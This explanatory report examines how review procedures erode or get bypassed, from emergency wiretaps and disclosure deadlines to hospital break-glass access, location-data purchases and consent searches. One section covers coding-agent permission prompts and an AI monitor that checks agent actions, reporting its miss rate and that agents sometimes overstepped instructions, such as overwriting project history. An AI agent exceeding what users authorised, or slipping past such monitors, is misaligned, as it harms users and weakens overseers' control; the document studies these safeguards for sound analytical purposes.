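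A longer time limit for emergency wiretaps leaves more time to prepare a careful application, but it also allows more surveillance without independent review, and throwing out the evidence later does not undo that surveillance. If judges would refuse 5 of every 100 emergency wiretaps, a 24-hour limit permits up to 5 days of unjustified listening in total, and a seven-day limit permits up to 35.

### Head starts for defenders

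Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw in a program tells the vendor privately and waits, usually 90 days, before publishing the details. Publishing immediately would alert users and attackers at the same time. The vendor is supposed to use the delay to write a patch. Anthropic applied the same idea to a whole capability when it gave selected defenders early access to its Claude Mythos model.

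The deadline matters because a vendor who expects indefinite secrecy has little reason to hurry. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Under the team's 90-day policy, vendors had by July 2025 fixed 95.5 per cent of reported flaws before the details came out. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, reported that the average repair time had fallen from about 80 days to 52 in three years.

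These figures come from the team that set the policy, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence that publicity changes vendors' behaviour. Once a flaw became public, the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment was almost two and a half times as high. For a vendor with a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any day, disclosure would cut the median wait from about 69 days to 28.

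Deadlines may also lead vendors to take longer than they need. The Zero Day Initiative, another programme that reports flaws, allows 120 days. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, the median time from report to release for the Initiative's fixed flaws was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. That is roughly twice Project Zero's average for 2021. The two programmes report different flaws to different vendors, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap, but a decade of medians just under the limit is hard to attribute to chance.

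*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) finds that disclosing critical security flaws faster does not necessarily get them repaired faster, because developing and installing patches has become the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 exploited flaws, which found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and created no urgency among companies to fix the problem.

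### When attackers find the flaw themselves

A head start disappears if an attacker finds the flaw independently during the wait. If attackers have a 2 per cent chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it within three months is about 6 per cent. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the three-month chance is about 49 per cent, and the secrecy mainly keeps users from protecting themselves.

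AI models have made this possibility more pressing. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it involved. A year earlier, Project Zero had begun announcing which product a flaw affected within a week of reporting it, reasoning that this alone would not materially help an attacker. That reasoning is less safe now that an attacker with AI agents may need so little information to find the flaw.

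In November 2026, two large reporters of software flaws shortened the time they wait before publishing them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish after a fixed 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team also dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed users for installing patches, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic reports that different finders increasingly discover the same flaws, but gives no rate.

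The risk that someone else will find a defender's flaw is substantial even in a test that appears to show little overlap. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo gave three AI models the same code from three open-source projects. Of 121 distinct potential issues, all three models found one, two found each of another 20, and only one found each of the remaining 100. But a defender who has found a flaw needs to know how often someone else has found it too. The models made 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it, and in 43 of those, or 30 per cent, at least one other model found the same issue. Those matches came from only two rival models, and an attacker can also run the defender's own model.

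Actual attacks have so far changed less than these policies might suggest. *SoK* reports that, among flaws a catalogue listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to mid-2026. Between 24 and 30 per cent were listed on or before the day of publication, so those attackers had not needed the announcement. In July 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had used very few of the flaws AI had found. The new deadlines are mostly a response to what attackers can now do, and records of detected attacks would lag behind a recent change.

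Shorter deadlines help only if vendors also fix flaws faster. Vendors warned Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws, make them handle its reports before more severe ones, and lead some companies to stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero therefore shortens its deadline in steps. Anthropic will negotiate separate dates for flaws in software that is slow to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

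### When a delay becomes a refusal

How much a delay harms a legitimate user depends on how fast the use loses its value, which may have nothing to do with how dangerous it is. A collector buying another pistol loses almost nothing by waiting a week, but someone whose former partner has threatened to come round tonight would get the gun too late. A waiting period affects that person in the same way as a buyer in a rage, because both are in a hurry. Delay works best where harmful uses are more urgent than legitimate ones. In surveillance, a kidnapping is both the most urgent case and one of the most justified, so a compulsory wait would block requests that should be granted.

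With software flaws, people who never agreed to the delay bear part of the risk. A hospital might switch off a vulnerable feature if it knew about the flaw, but for 90 days only the vendor and the researcher are supposed to know.

As with the ninety-day licence described earlier, a delay amounts to a refusal once *V*(*d*) falls below the effort of applying. Hadah and colleagues note that Massachusetts and New York have no explicit statutory waiting period for guns, but their licensing requirements can delay a purchase considerably. An open-ended delay is harder to challenge than a refusal because the applicant has no decision to appeal.

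The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must, within a brief, fixed period, either license a film or go to court to stop it, so the board could no longer suppress a film by doing nothing. That rule suits films, where a mistaken approval does little harm. Background checks on gun buyers also have a short deadline that favours the applicant, and one unfinished review was enough to let Roof buy a gun.

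## How repetition, automation and exceptions weaken a procedure

Erosion weakens a procedure without changing its wording. The rules still require a signature or a written reason, but in the earlier model's terms, the effort of getting one (*e*) has fallen, nearly every request succeeds (*q* is close to one), or the chance of a sanction (*p*) has fallen. The best evidence on how this happens comes from hospitals and, more recently, from software that prompts people for permission many times a day.

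### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and interrupts if it finds a problem such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports override rates of 46 to 96 per cent. These rates have not fallen in two decades. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports rates of 58 to 95 per cent in early studies and 91 to 96 per cent in recent ones. It also reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 alerts.

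Many of these overrides are correct because the alerts are wrong. The studies in the review judged from 29 to 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers a teaching hospital whose software produced 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88 per cent of them. Pharmacists checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of those. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half of all alerts.

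If the overrides that pharmacists checked were typical, nearly 1,100 of the 33,900 overrides needed correcting, and the doctors were right to override the rest of the alerts. Being right that often makes overriding a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a kind of automatism, which leads clinicians to miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

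Removing insignificant alerts can make staff more willing to accept the rest. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Of these, 92 per cent were clinically insignificant, so about four mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it, cutting the alerts by 75 per cent, and staff accepted the new ones more readily. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, the share that mattered rose from one in twelve to one in three.

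Repetition doesn't make people ignore every alert, either. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns alerts that appear only if a genetic test shows that the patient breaks down certain common painkillers slowly. Prescribers accepted 63 per cent of them overall. These alerts were rare and usually worth reading, and although their number grew from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, the acceptance rate was 60 per cent in both years. Prescribers accepted 912 of 949 alerts (96 per cent) for patients with no record of taking such a painkiller before, but 40 per cent for patients who had taken one. In the second group, the doctor often knew something relevant that the software did not take into account.

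### Permission prompts for a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on its user's computer. Some commands can delete files or send data to strangers, so by default the agent used to ask for approval before each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

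As with Utah's judges, an approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic also tested reviewers directly, which nobody has done with the judges. It paid 1,053 people to do coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

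The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which would explain some of the decline. Even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

By contrast, the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them for a whole piece of work. People often reject a plan just because they want a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution. But the figure does show that people read a request that comes rarely and affects the next hour of their work.

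Many users had also bypassed the prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

### When requests grow and reviewers do not

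Fatigue makes people read less carefully in the time they have. Volume reduces the time itself. If *R* reviewers each have *H* minutes a day and receive *N* requests between them, the average time per request is

*t* = *R* × *H* / *N*.

Suppose an office has four reviewers with six hours each, or 1,440 minutes a day, and a proper review takes five minutes.

| Requests per day | Minutes available for each | Share that could get a five-minute review |
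|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12 | All |
| 288 | 5 | All |
| 480 | 3 | 60% |
| 1,440 | 1 | 20% |
| 5,760 | 0.25 | 5% |

No change is visible when the office passes 288 requests, because the reviewers still sign every form and the backlog need not grow. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that the median review in Utah's warrant system took three minutes, and that a tenth of applications were approved within one minute. That system would look much like the lower half of this table. The growth in Utah's applications between 2017 and 2020 would cut the time for each by about a third if judges' hours stayed the same.

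With 1,440 requests, the office could skim them all for a minute each, or read 288 properly and let the rest through unread. Reading a random fifth would find about a fifth of the defects. Skimming might find more if the defects are obvious, such as a missing signature, but almost none if finding them requires following the argument from the facts to the search. Sampling also leaves an accurate record of which requests nobody read. Offices seldom sample, because the rule usually requires a signature on every request.

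Hiring more reviewers would restore the time lost from each review, but their posts are easy to leave vacant, as happened in the FBI's audit office. Meanwhile, applicants learn that weak requests pass and send more of them, which leaves even less time for each review.

### Exceptions that become the normal route

A patient may die while a doctor looks for someone with the right to open a locked record, so hospital systems include break-glass exceptions, which let staff authorise themselves. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital records system and found the exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that staff had opened about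 half of some 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that about 45 per cent of users had done so.

A record counts towards the half even if twenty people opened it normally and one used an exception, so exceptions make up a smaller share of all openings. Røstad later put that share at about 17 per cent, or 54,096 uses in one month at eight hospitals. Nearly all involved a general exception meant for needs the access rules had not foreseen. Staff used the separate emergency override only 67 times.

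Few of these people can have been facing an emergency, and most were probably doing their jobs. The systems gave access by role and department, but patients move between departments and their diagnoses change. Suppose a surgical ward asks a heart specialist about a patient. The specialist doesn't belong to the ward, so has to declare an exception to give the advice. After a month of doing this every day, the specialist no longer thinks of it as an exception. The access rules are also less likely to be fixed, because a doctor who can get around them with a few clicks has little reason to ask anyone to change them.

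When honest staff use an exception all day, a snooping colleague's log entry looks like everyone else's. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the log was too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, to audit for misuse. Eight years later, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's auditor general (Riksrevisjonen), found much the same at four hospital trusts. The preset reasons fitted the staff's work poorly, and the software accepted any word or character as a reason. The Oslo trust recorded more than 100 million look-ups a year. St. Olavs, another of the four, estimated that it checked its logs about ten times a year. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one employee's use of the exception opened the patient's record to other staff for 24 hours.

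A hospital can use its exception log to find faults in the ordinary access rules. Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons pointed to needs the ordinary rules could have met. If requests for a specialist's advice account for many exceptions, for instance, the request itself could open the record to that specialist for a few days. Giving everyone wide access from the start is easier and also reduces exceptions, but it leaves the hospital with less control. Riksrevisjonen criticised St. Olavs for ordinary access that was already very broad.

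### When software writes the request

Some procedures restrain people only because the paperwork is tedious. In the earlier example, $500 of paperwork made tracking a car too expensive for a detective with a hunch worth $600. If software drafts the application and an officer spends half an hour checking it, the paperwork costs $25 and the total falls to $265. The hunch is worth pursuing again, even though the law has not changed. Pearl, writing about electronic warrants, argues that "certain things should be difficult". A drafting tool removes more of that difficulty than a website did.

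A language model can write a fluent reason for any search, even one with no facts behind it. If people let it write their reasons, having to give a reason no longer makes them notice that they have no facts. Machine-written reasons would also hide the kind of carelessness that was visible in the licence-plate logs, where people entered jokes and strings of dots.

Police have begun to use such tools for incident reports, which often supply the facts for a later affidavit. Companies such as Axon, which makes body cameras, sell software that drafts a report from the camera's audio. Immigration agents in the United States have also used ChatGPT, and Fortune (2025) linked the practice to inaccurate reports. Specialist products like Axon's mostly don't analyse the video because, the companies say, programs that try to describe images don't work well enough. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, the law professor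 who wrote *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, told Fortune that AI applications differ widely in how they describe a colour or a facial expression. Probable cause can depend on details like whether a driver looked frightened.

There is still little public evidence on the quality of these reports, and none of it shows how many warrant applications are now first drafted by AI. Courts are preparing for such applications anyway. *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, from the National Center for State Courts, advises judges on what to look for, but following its guidance will take time that hurried judges do not have.

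Software also removes the labour of reading what an agency has collected. Suppose, using invented prices, that an analyst is paid $50 an hour and can read 200 messages an hour. Reading a million messages then costs $250,000, so nobody does it without a good reason. If a language model can read each message for a tenth of a cent, reading the million costs $1,000. The hours people spent reading were one of the last practical limits on automated surveillance. A rule that applies when an employee opens a message will not replace that limit unless it also covers a model that reads the message and reports on it.

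### Software that reads the request

The same technology could help reviewers regain some of the time they have lost. A court could use a language model to extract the facts from each affidavit, as the researchers did in Utah, and to point out gaps in the argument for the search.

The strongest evidence for this comes from Anthropic's replacement for its permission prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model checks each potentially harmful command and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Given the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the paid testers, it blocked 937, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that it had let through, so having a tester review what the model let through would have raised the total only to 943.

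Anthropic sells the product and gains if people can leave it running, but that interest can hardly explain a gap between 14 and 89 per cent. Its figures from real use are less convincing, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Among sessions flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

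The software does worse on harder cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Usually the software had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

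Anthropic's designers also withhold the agent's explanations from the model that checks its actions, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The checking model receives only the user's request and the agent's proposed action. A judge's software assistant could not easily work this way, because an affidavit is itself an explanation, written by the party that wants the search. To test the affidavit, the software would need the case file or the camera footage. If it had only the affidavit, it would favor good drafting, and officers could keep revising a draft until it passed a similar tool.

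Judges might also come to trust the tool's assessment as readily as coders clicked through prompts. It may be better to let software handle routine requests and send only a few to people. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and if users see only those requests, they may read them as closely as they read plans. This suits a coding agent better than a court, because a warrant depends on a judge having read the request.

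### Getting used to small intrusions

A procedure can also weaken because people outside it come to accept more intrusion. Hartzog, Selinger and Johanna Gunawan gave the name "privacy nicks" to intrusions too slight to complain about, such as one more doorbell camera or one more app that asks for a location. The law tends to judge each nick by the harm it does alone, which is close to nothing, but each one makes the next seem less strange. In the United States this can also weaken legal protection, because courts protect the privacy that people reasonably expect, and people who are used to being watched expect less.

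Procedures can change in the same way. Congress extended the time limit for emergency wiretaps twice, each time starting from the limit then in force, leaving it seven times as long as it was originally.

The argument is hard to test because acceptance of a camera may rise out of habit or because people have seen it help solve a burglary. Acceptance can also fall. The *Chatrie* ruling extended protection to location data that phone users had been handing over for years, and dozens of American towns turned against plate readers in 2026. In both cases people had learned from a court record or a search log details that had been easy to overlook. Habituation seems to depend partly on people not being reminded that a power is in use, which is another reason to publish how often officials use it.

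### Measuring erosion

An organisation can watch for erosion with records that most approval systems already hold or could easily add.

| Measure | Sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | It falls as volume rises, or long requests take no longer than short ones | More of the requests follow a familiar template |
| Refusal rate | It falls while applications become easier to send | Applicants screen their own requests better |
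| Exception share | It rises, or the same people and reasons recur | The ordinary route doesn't cover a legitimate need |
| Copied reasons | More entries repeat earlier ones almost word for word | The cases really are alike |

Because each sign has an innocent explanation, the trend matters more than the level, and two signs together are more worrying than one. These measures become less reliable once people know about them. A reviewer who is being timed can leave a request open without reading it. AI drafting will make searching for copied reasons ineffective, since a model can word the same empty justification differently every time. Auditors will have to compare the stated facts with the case file instead.

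Planting defective requests is a more reliable test. An office could slip 50 into the queue each quarter and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 40 in one quarter and 25 in the next, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. A court could not put false affidavits before a judge who might sign them, but it could take old applications, delete a crucial fact from some, and ask judges to decide them all in a training system that issues no warrants. The judges would know they were being tested, so the result would show how well they review at their best.

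## Reaching the same capability by another path

When a review procedure erodes, the gatekeeper's records show signs such as shorter reviews and vaguer reasons. Those records may show no sign of bypass, in which officials who find the procedure burdensome get the same result by a path it does not cover. The few requests that still reach the gatekeeper may be careful and well documented.

Bypass takes four main forms:

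- **Buying.** An agency pays for data that it would need permission to seize.
- **Consent.** An officer asks the person to agree, which usually removes the need for anyone else's permission.
- **Borrowing.** A body uses someone else's access, as when police who may not run facial recognition ask a neighbouring force to do it.
- **Redefinition.** Officials describe the act so that the rule no longer applies, as happened at the FBI while nobody treated its message filter as a search.

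In the earlier model, if the guarded path costs *e*₁ + *p*₁ × *S*₁ and a second path costs *e*₂ + *p*₂ × *S*₂, the person goes ahead when *V* exceeds the smaller of the two. Suppose a month of tracking costs $740 with a warrant and $100 without one. Doubling the paperwork for the warrant then deters nobody who would accept tracking without one. Police may still prefer the warrant if they need evidence for a trial, but warrantless tracking works just as well for a lead they can follow up by other means.

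### How location data reaches an agency

Under *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police normally need a warrant to demand location records from a phone carrier or from Google, but neither case involved a sale of such records. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* traces how similar data gets from a phone to a government analyst. It starts with an app that has permission to read the phone's location, such as a weather or coupon app. Some data brokers pay the developer to include code that sends them the location, sometimes even when the app is closed. Others collect it from the automated auctions that fill advertising space. Before an advert appears, the auction can broadcast the phone's advertising ID and coordinates to many bidders, and even losing bidders can keep the data.

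Gravy Analytics combined data from many suppliers, and its subsidiary Venntel sold it to government customers. Venntel advertised coverage of more than 250 million devices. Another company, Babel Street, sold a search tool called Locate X. Its users can draw a fence around any place on a map, list the phones that were inside it, and follow each phone's movements over weeks or months. This is close to what the Virginia police asked Google for in *Chatrie*, except that no judge has to approve the search.

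US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) paid Venntel more than $2 million under contracts from 2019 and 2020, and nearly $3 million for a Babel Street subscription in 2020. CBP logged more than 55,000 searches of two location databases in those two fiscal years. If these contracts paid for those searches, the average cost was roughly $90 per search. But a subscription has a flat fee, so another search adds no charge and takes an analyst only a few minutes, which makes even a weak hunch worth checking.

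### The legal case for buying

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts what phone and email companies may give the government, but it predates the modern data trade and generally doesn't cover data brokers. A company that may not hand its customers' records to the FBI can therefore sell them to a broker, which can sell them to the FBI. The Brennan Center calls such data "effectively laundered through a middleman", as Resch reports.

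The constitutional argument is less settled. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes. A panel that reported to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2022) suggested four theories that might support this position, without endorsing any of them:

- Some commercial data, such as topographical maps, does not affect anyone's privacy.
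- Some data falls outside *Carpenter*, so the third-party doctrine still defeats any claim to privacy.
- *Carpenter* does not apply to intelligence work, because courts treat some government activities as a "special need" separate from ordinary policing.
- The seller shares the customer's interest in the data and can consent to its release, much as one housemate can let the police into a shared home.

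According to the ACLU's account of a heavily redacted legal memo, lawyers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also distinguished bought data from the records in *Carpenter* because the bought data carries an advertising number instead of a name or phone number. This distinction is weak because the addresses where a phone spends every night and every working day soon reveal its owner. Resch cites a 2013 study in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in a dataset of 1.5 million.

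### What the intelligence agencies' own panel found

The panel, whose report the government published in June 2023, accepted that commercial data is valuable for intelligence but found that the agencies' rules were outdated. The rules classify data that anybody can buy as "publicly available", a category that once meant newspapers and telephone directories. Agencies are also supposed to prefer the least intrusive method of collection, and the CIA's guidelines generally put publicly available information in the least intrusive category. As a result, a rule meant to protect privacy encourages agencies to buy data on millions of people instead of seeking information about one.

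The agencies also did not know how much they were buying. An attempt in early 2021 to survey their purchases did not produce complete or reliable results. They also get some data without buying it, for example from another agency or a foreign government. The panel recommended a catalogue of commercial data, common standards for acquiring it and stricter guidance on sensitive material. It did not recommend that agencies stop buying, partly because foreign governments can buy the same data.

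DIA funded another agency that bought phone location data from around the world and shared it with DIA. DIA put the American data in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leadership. Staff received permission five times in two and a half years. CBP's 55,000 searches in two years are not a fair comparison, because the two agencies do different work. Still, DIA's example shows that an agency can require permission to search data even if it needed none to acquire it.

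In a follow-up statement, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2024) acknowledged that data often considered harmless can raise significant privacy concerns when analysts combine it.

### Agencies that stopped and started again

Agencies have found it easy to ignore internal rules on buying data. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought and used phone location data without following the department's privacy policies, which required an approved privacy assessment before the purchase (DHS OIG, 2023). Resch adds that staff shared accounts, which makes a log much less useful, and that one CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers.

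CBP said it had no need for the data after its contracts expired in fiscal year 2023, and ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using it. But ICE was also seeking privacy approvals to use such data again (FedScoop, *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*). In autumn 2025, it signed a $2.3 million contract with another company, PenLink, for tools that include phone location searches. In March 2026, Cox used an internal document to show that some of CBP's data had come from the online advertising industry (*CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, 2026). That month, the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026).

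Courts have had little chance to rule on these purchases. Published terms for Locate X forbid customers from citing its data in court documents or using it as the basis for a warrant. An agent can find a suspect with the tool, then build the case from interviews and physical surveillance. If the defendant never learns about the search, nobody asks a judge whether it was lawful. The chance of a sanction, *p*, is therefore close to zero on this path, even if the search was unconstitutional.

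### The argument after *Chatrie*

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide in *Chatrie* whether the government may buy location data, but its reasoning makes some of the theories for allowing it harder to defend. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that people keep their constitutional protection when they use an ordinary phone app, so it would make little sense for them to lose it because the government paid the company. By the same reasoning, Venntel's claim that its data was "100 percent opt-in" matters less.

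The ruling most weakens the theory that the third-party doctrine covers location data. It leaves the "special need" theory largely intact, because *Chatrie* was an ordinary robbery case. It also doesn't formally reject the theory that a seller can consent, since Google was answering a warrant, not volunteering data. But if users have not truly shared their movements with a company, it is harder to see why the company may consent on their behalf.

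Laperruque and Ringrose expect litigation to take years, and think Congress could act faster by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. This bill would stop agencies from buying records from brokers when the agencies would need a court order to demand those records. The House of Representatives passed a version in April 2024, but the Senate did not. A broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would also require warrants for such purchases. It had still not passed when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argued for it in August.

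These bills would stop the FBI from buying data that a foreign intelligence service or a private stalker could still buy, which is the best objection to them. But the government can arrest and deport people and those buyers cannot, and that power is a reason for stricter rules on what it may learn. Restricting sellers would limit the other buyers too. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has barred a company called InMarket from selling or licensing location data.

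### Asking drivers for consent

American police can search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause. If the driver agrees to the search, they do not need probable cause either. Ross (2023), in *Abolishing Police Consent Searches Through Legislation*, estimates that consent searches make up over 90 per cent of all searches of cars and pedestrians, though nobody collects reliable national figures. Officers do not have to tell drivers that they can refuse, and drivers may be afraid to.

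Some cities have responded by requiring written consent. Under the sample policy in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Obtaining Written Consent for Searches* (2023), the officer explains the search and the right to refuse, then asks for a signature. The form takes the officer some time, but its main effect may be that the driver learns they can refuse. Austin and Dallas also changed their policies, according to the financial firm Palisades Hudson. The most detailed evidence comes from two cities in North Carolina, where police have had to record the legal basis and result of every traffic search since 2002.

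Fayetteville introduced the requirement in March 2012. *The use and effectiveness of investigative police stops* (Epp and Erhardt, 2020) found that consent searches there fell by 95 per cent, from 4.2 to 0.22 a month per 10,000 residents. Police made fewer searches overall, but the amount of contraband they found did not change detectably. The share of searches in which they found something rose by about seven percentage points, from about 17 per cent. Epp and Erhardt caution that the city had debated the policy for months, so officers may have changed their behaviour in advance.

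Durham adopted written consent for searches in October 2014, with a very different result. *Summary of Durham Stops and Searches Before and After Written Consent Policy* (Baumgartner, Epp and Shoub, 2015) compared the six months before the change with the six months after it.

| Type of search in Durham | Monthly average before | Monthly average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With consent | 62.33 | 28.67 | −54% |
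| With probable cause | 31.00 | 79.50 | +156% |
| After an arrest | 6.00 | 9.17 | +53% |
| All searches | 102.33 | 122.33 | +20% |

Consent searches fell by more than half, but searches based on probable cause rose by even more. This shift is clear even though the rise in total searches is reported as statistically insignificant in the summary's text and as significant in its tables.

The shift has two possible explanations. Officers who already had probable cause may previously have asked for consent anyway, because a search with two justifications is harder to challenge, and then stopped asking. Or officers may have begun claiming probable cause on thin evidence, which would be a bypass. The share of probable-cause searches that found contraband would help distinguish the two, since it should fall if the evidence became thinner. The Durham summary does not give that figure.

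Later research suggests that police lose little by giving up consent searches. Dias, Epp and colleagues found in *Consent searches* that agencies relying heavily on consent recovered about as much contraband as agencies that searched much less but relied more on probable cause.

### Measuring displacement

Dividing the rise in unguarded use by the fall in guarded use gives a simple measure of displacement:

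*D* = (rise in unguarded use) / (fall in guarded use).

If *D* is 0, nobody switched paths. If *D* is 1, the total is unchanged, and if it is above 1, the total has grown. "Unguarded" means only that the new procedure does not cover the use. An officer in Durham still needed probable cause to search without consent, but did not need anyone's agreement beforehand. If we count only the probable-cause searches, Durham's *D* was 48.5 / 33.67, or 1.44.

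The evidence of substitution in Fayetteville depends on the period studied. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the two years before the change with the two years after and found no substitution, since probable-cause searches also fell. The longer averages in Epp and Erhardt are consistent with some substitution. Consent searches made up 52 per cent of all searches before the change and 4 per cent after it, which implies that other searches rose from about 3.9 to 5.3 a month per 10,000 residents. That gives a *D* of about 0.35, though rounding in the 4 per cent figure alone could put it between 0.2 and 0.55. The earlier period also covers ten years, in which much else may have changed.

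An invented example shows how much displacement matters. Officials use a capability 1,000 times a month through a guarded path and 500 times through an unguarded one. A new procedure then cuts guarded use by 90 per cent, to 100 times a month.

| Displacement, *D* | Guarded use | Unguarded use | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 600 | −60% |
| 0.35 | 100 | 815 | 915 | −39% |
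| 0.6 | 100 | 1,040 | 1,140 | −24% |
| 1 | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 1.44 | 100 | 1,796 | 1,896 | +26% |

An agency that publishes only the fall in use through the gate would report 90 per cent in every row. The overall fall is *s* × *g* × (1 − *D*), where *s* is the share of use that originally went through the gate and *g* is the proportional fall there. When *D* is 0.6, the overall fall is 0.667 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 24 per cent.

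The measure attributes the whole rise in unguarded use to the procedure, though some of it might have happened anyway. Researchers could correct for this by subtracting the change over the same months in a similar city with no new rule, which North Carolina's statewide records would allow. Unguarded use may also be impossible to count, or may include uses that nobody would have attempted under the procedure. CBP, for example, would hardly have applied for 55,000 warrants. Most of those searches probably happened because they were easy, so they are better seen as new surveillance than as displaced warrant applications.

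### Covering the route or the capability

If a rule requires police to get a warrant before demanding location records from a phone company, it doesn't cover records they buy or borrow. A broader rule could cover the capability by requiring a warrant to find out where someone's phone has been, however police get the data. The narrower rule is easier to write and follow. The broader one needs exceptions, such as for a family that shares a missing hiker's location with rescuers, and each exception adds a term that lawyers can redefine.

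A rule against buying data would cover more routes than the current law, but it might not cover data that another agency supplies for free. A procedure is more reliable when it applies to a step that every route shares. Location data may come from a carrier, an app, a broker or another agency, but somebody has to search it to learn anything about a particular person. DIA required approval for that search. Similarly, a police department could make officers justify every car search to a supervisor, whatever its legal basis, so that they would gain nothing by switching from consent to probable cause.

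Some capabilities have no point where all the routes meet. For example, people can run open-weight or distilled AI models on their own computers. Even where the routes do meet, an agency may refuse to add a check. Legislators can still require the agency to count how often it uses each route and publish the totals. For location data, the agency would report the number of searches of purchased records alongside the number of warrants.

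## Hazards that have been both restricted by procedure and banned

Governments have used both procedural restrictions and bans to control cold medicines that people turn into methamphetamine, police facial recognition, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The evidence on cold medicines is by far the best, because American states tightened their rules at different times and police counted the illegal labs they found.

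### Cold medicines: logs and electronic tracking

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that small illegal labs in the United States used for years as the main ingredient in methamphetamine. Apart from the harm done by the drug, these labs catch fire and leave toxic waste in homes, motel rooms and cars.

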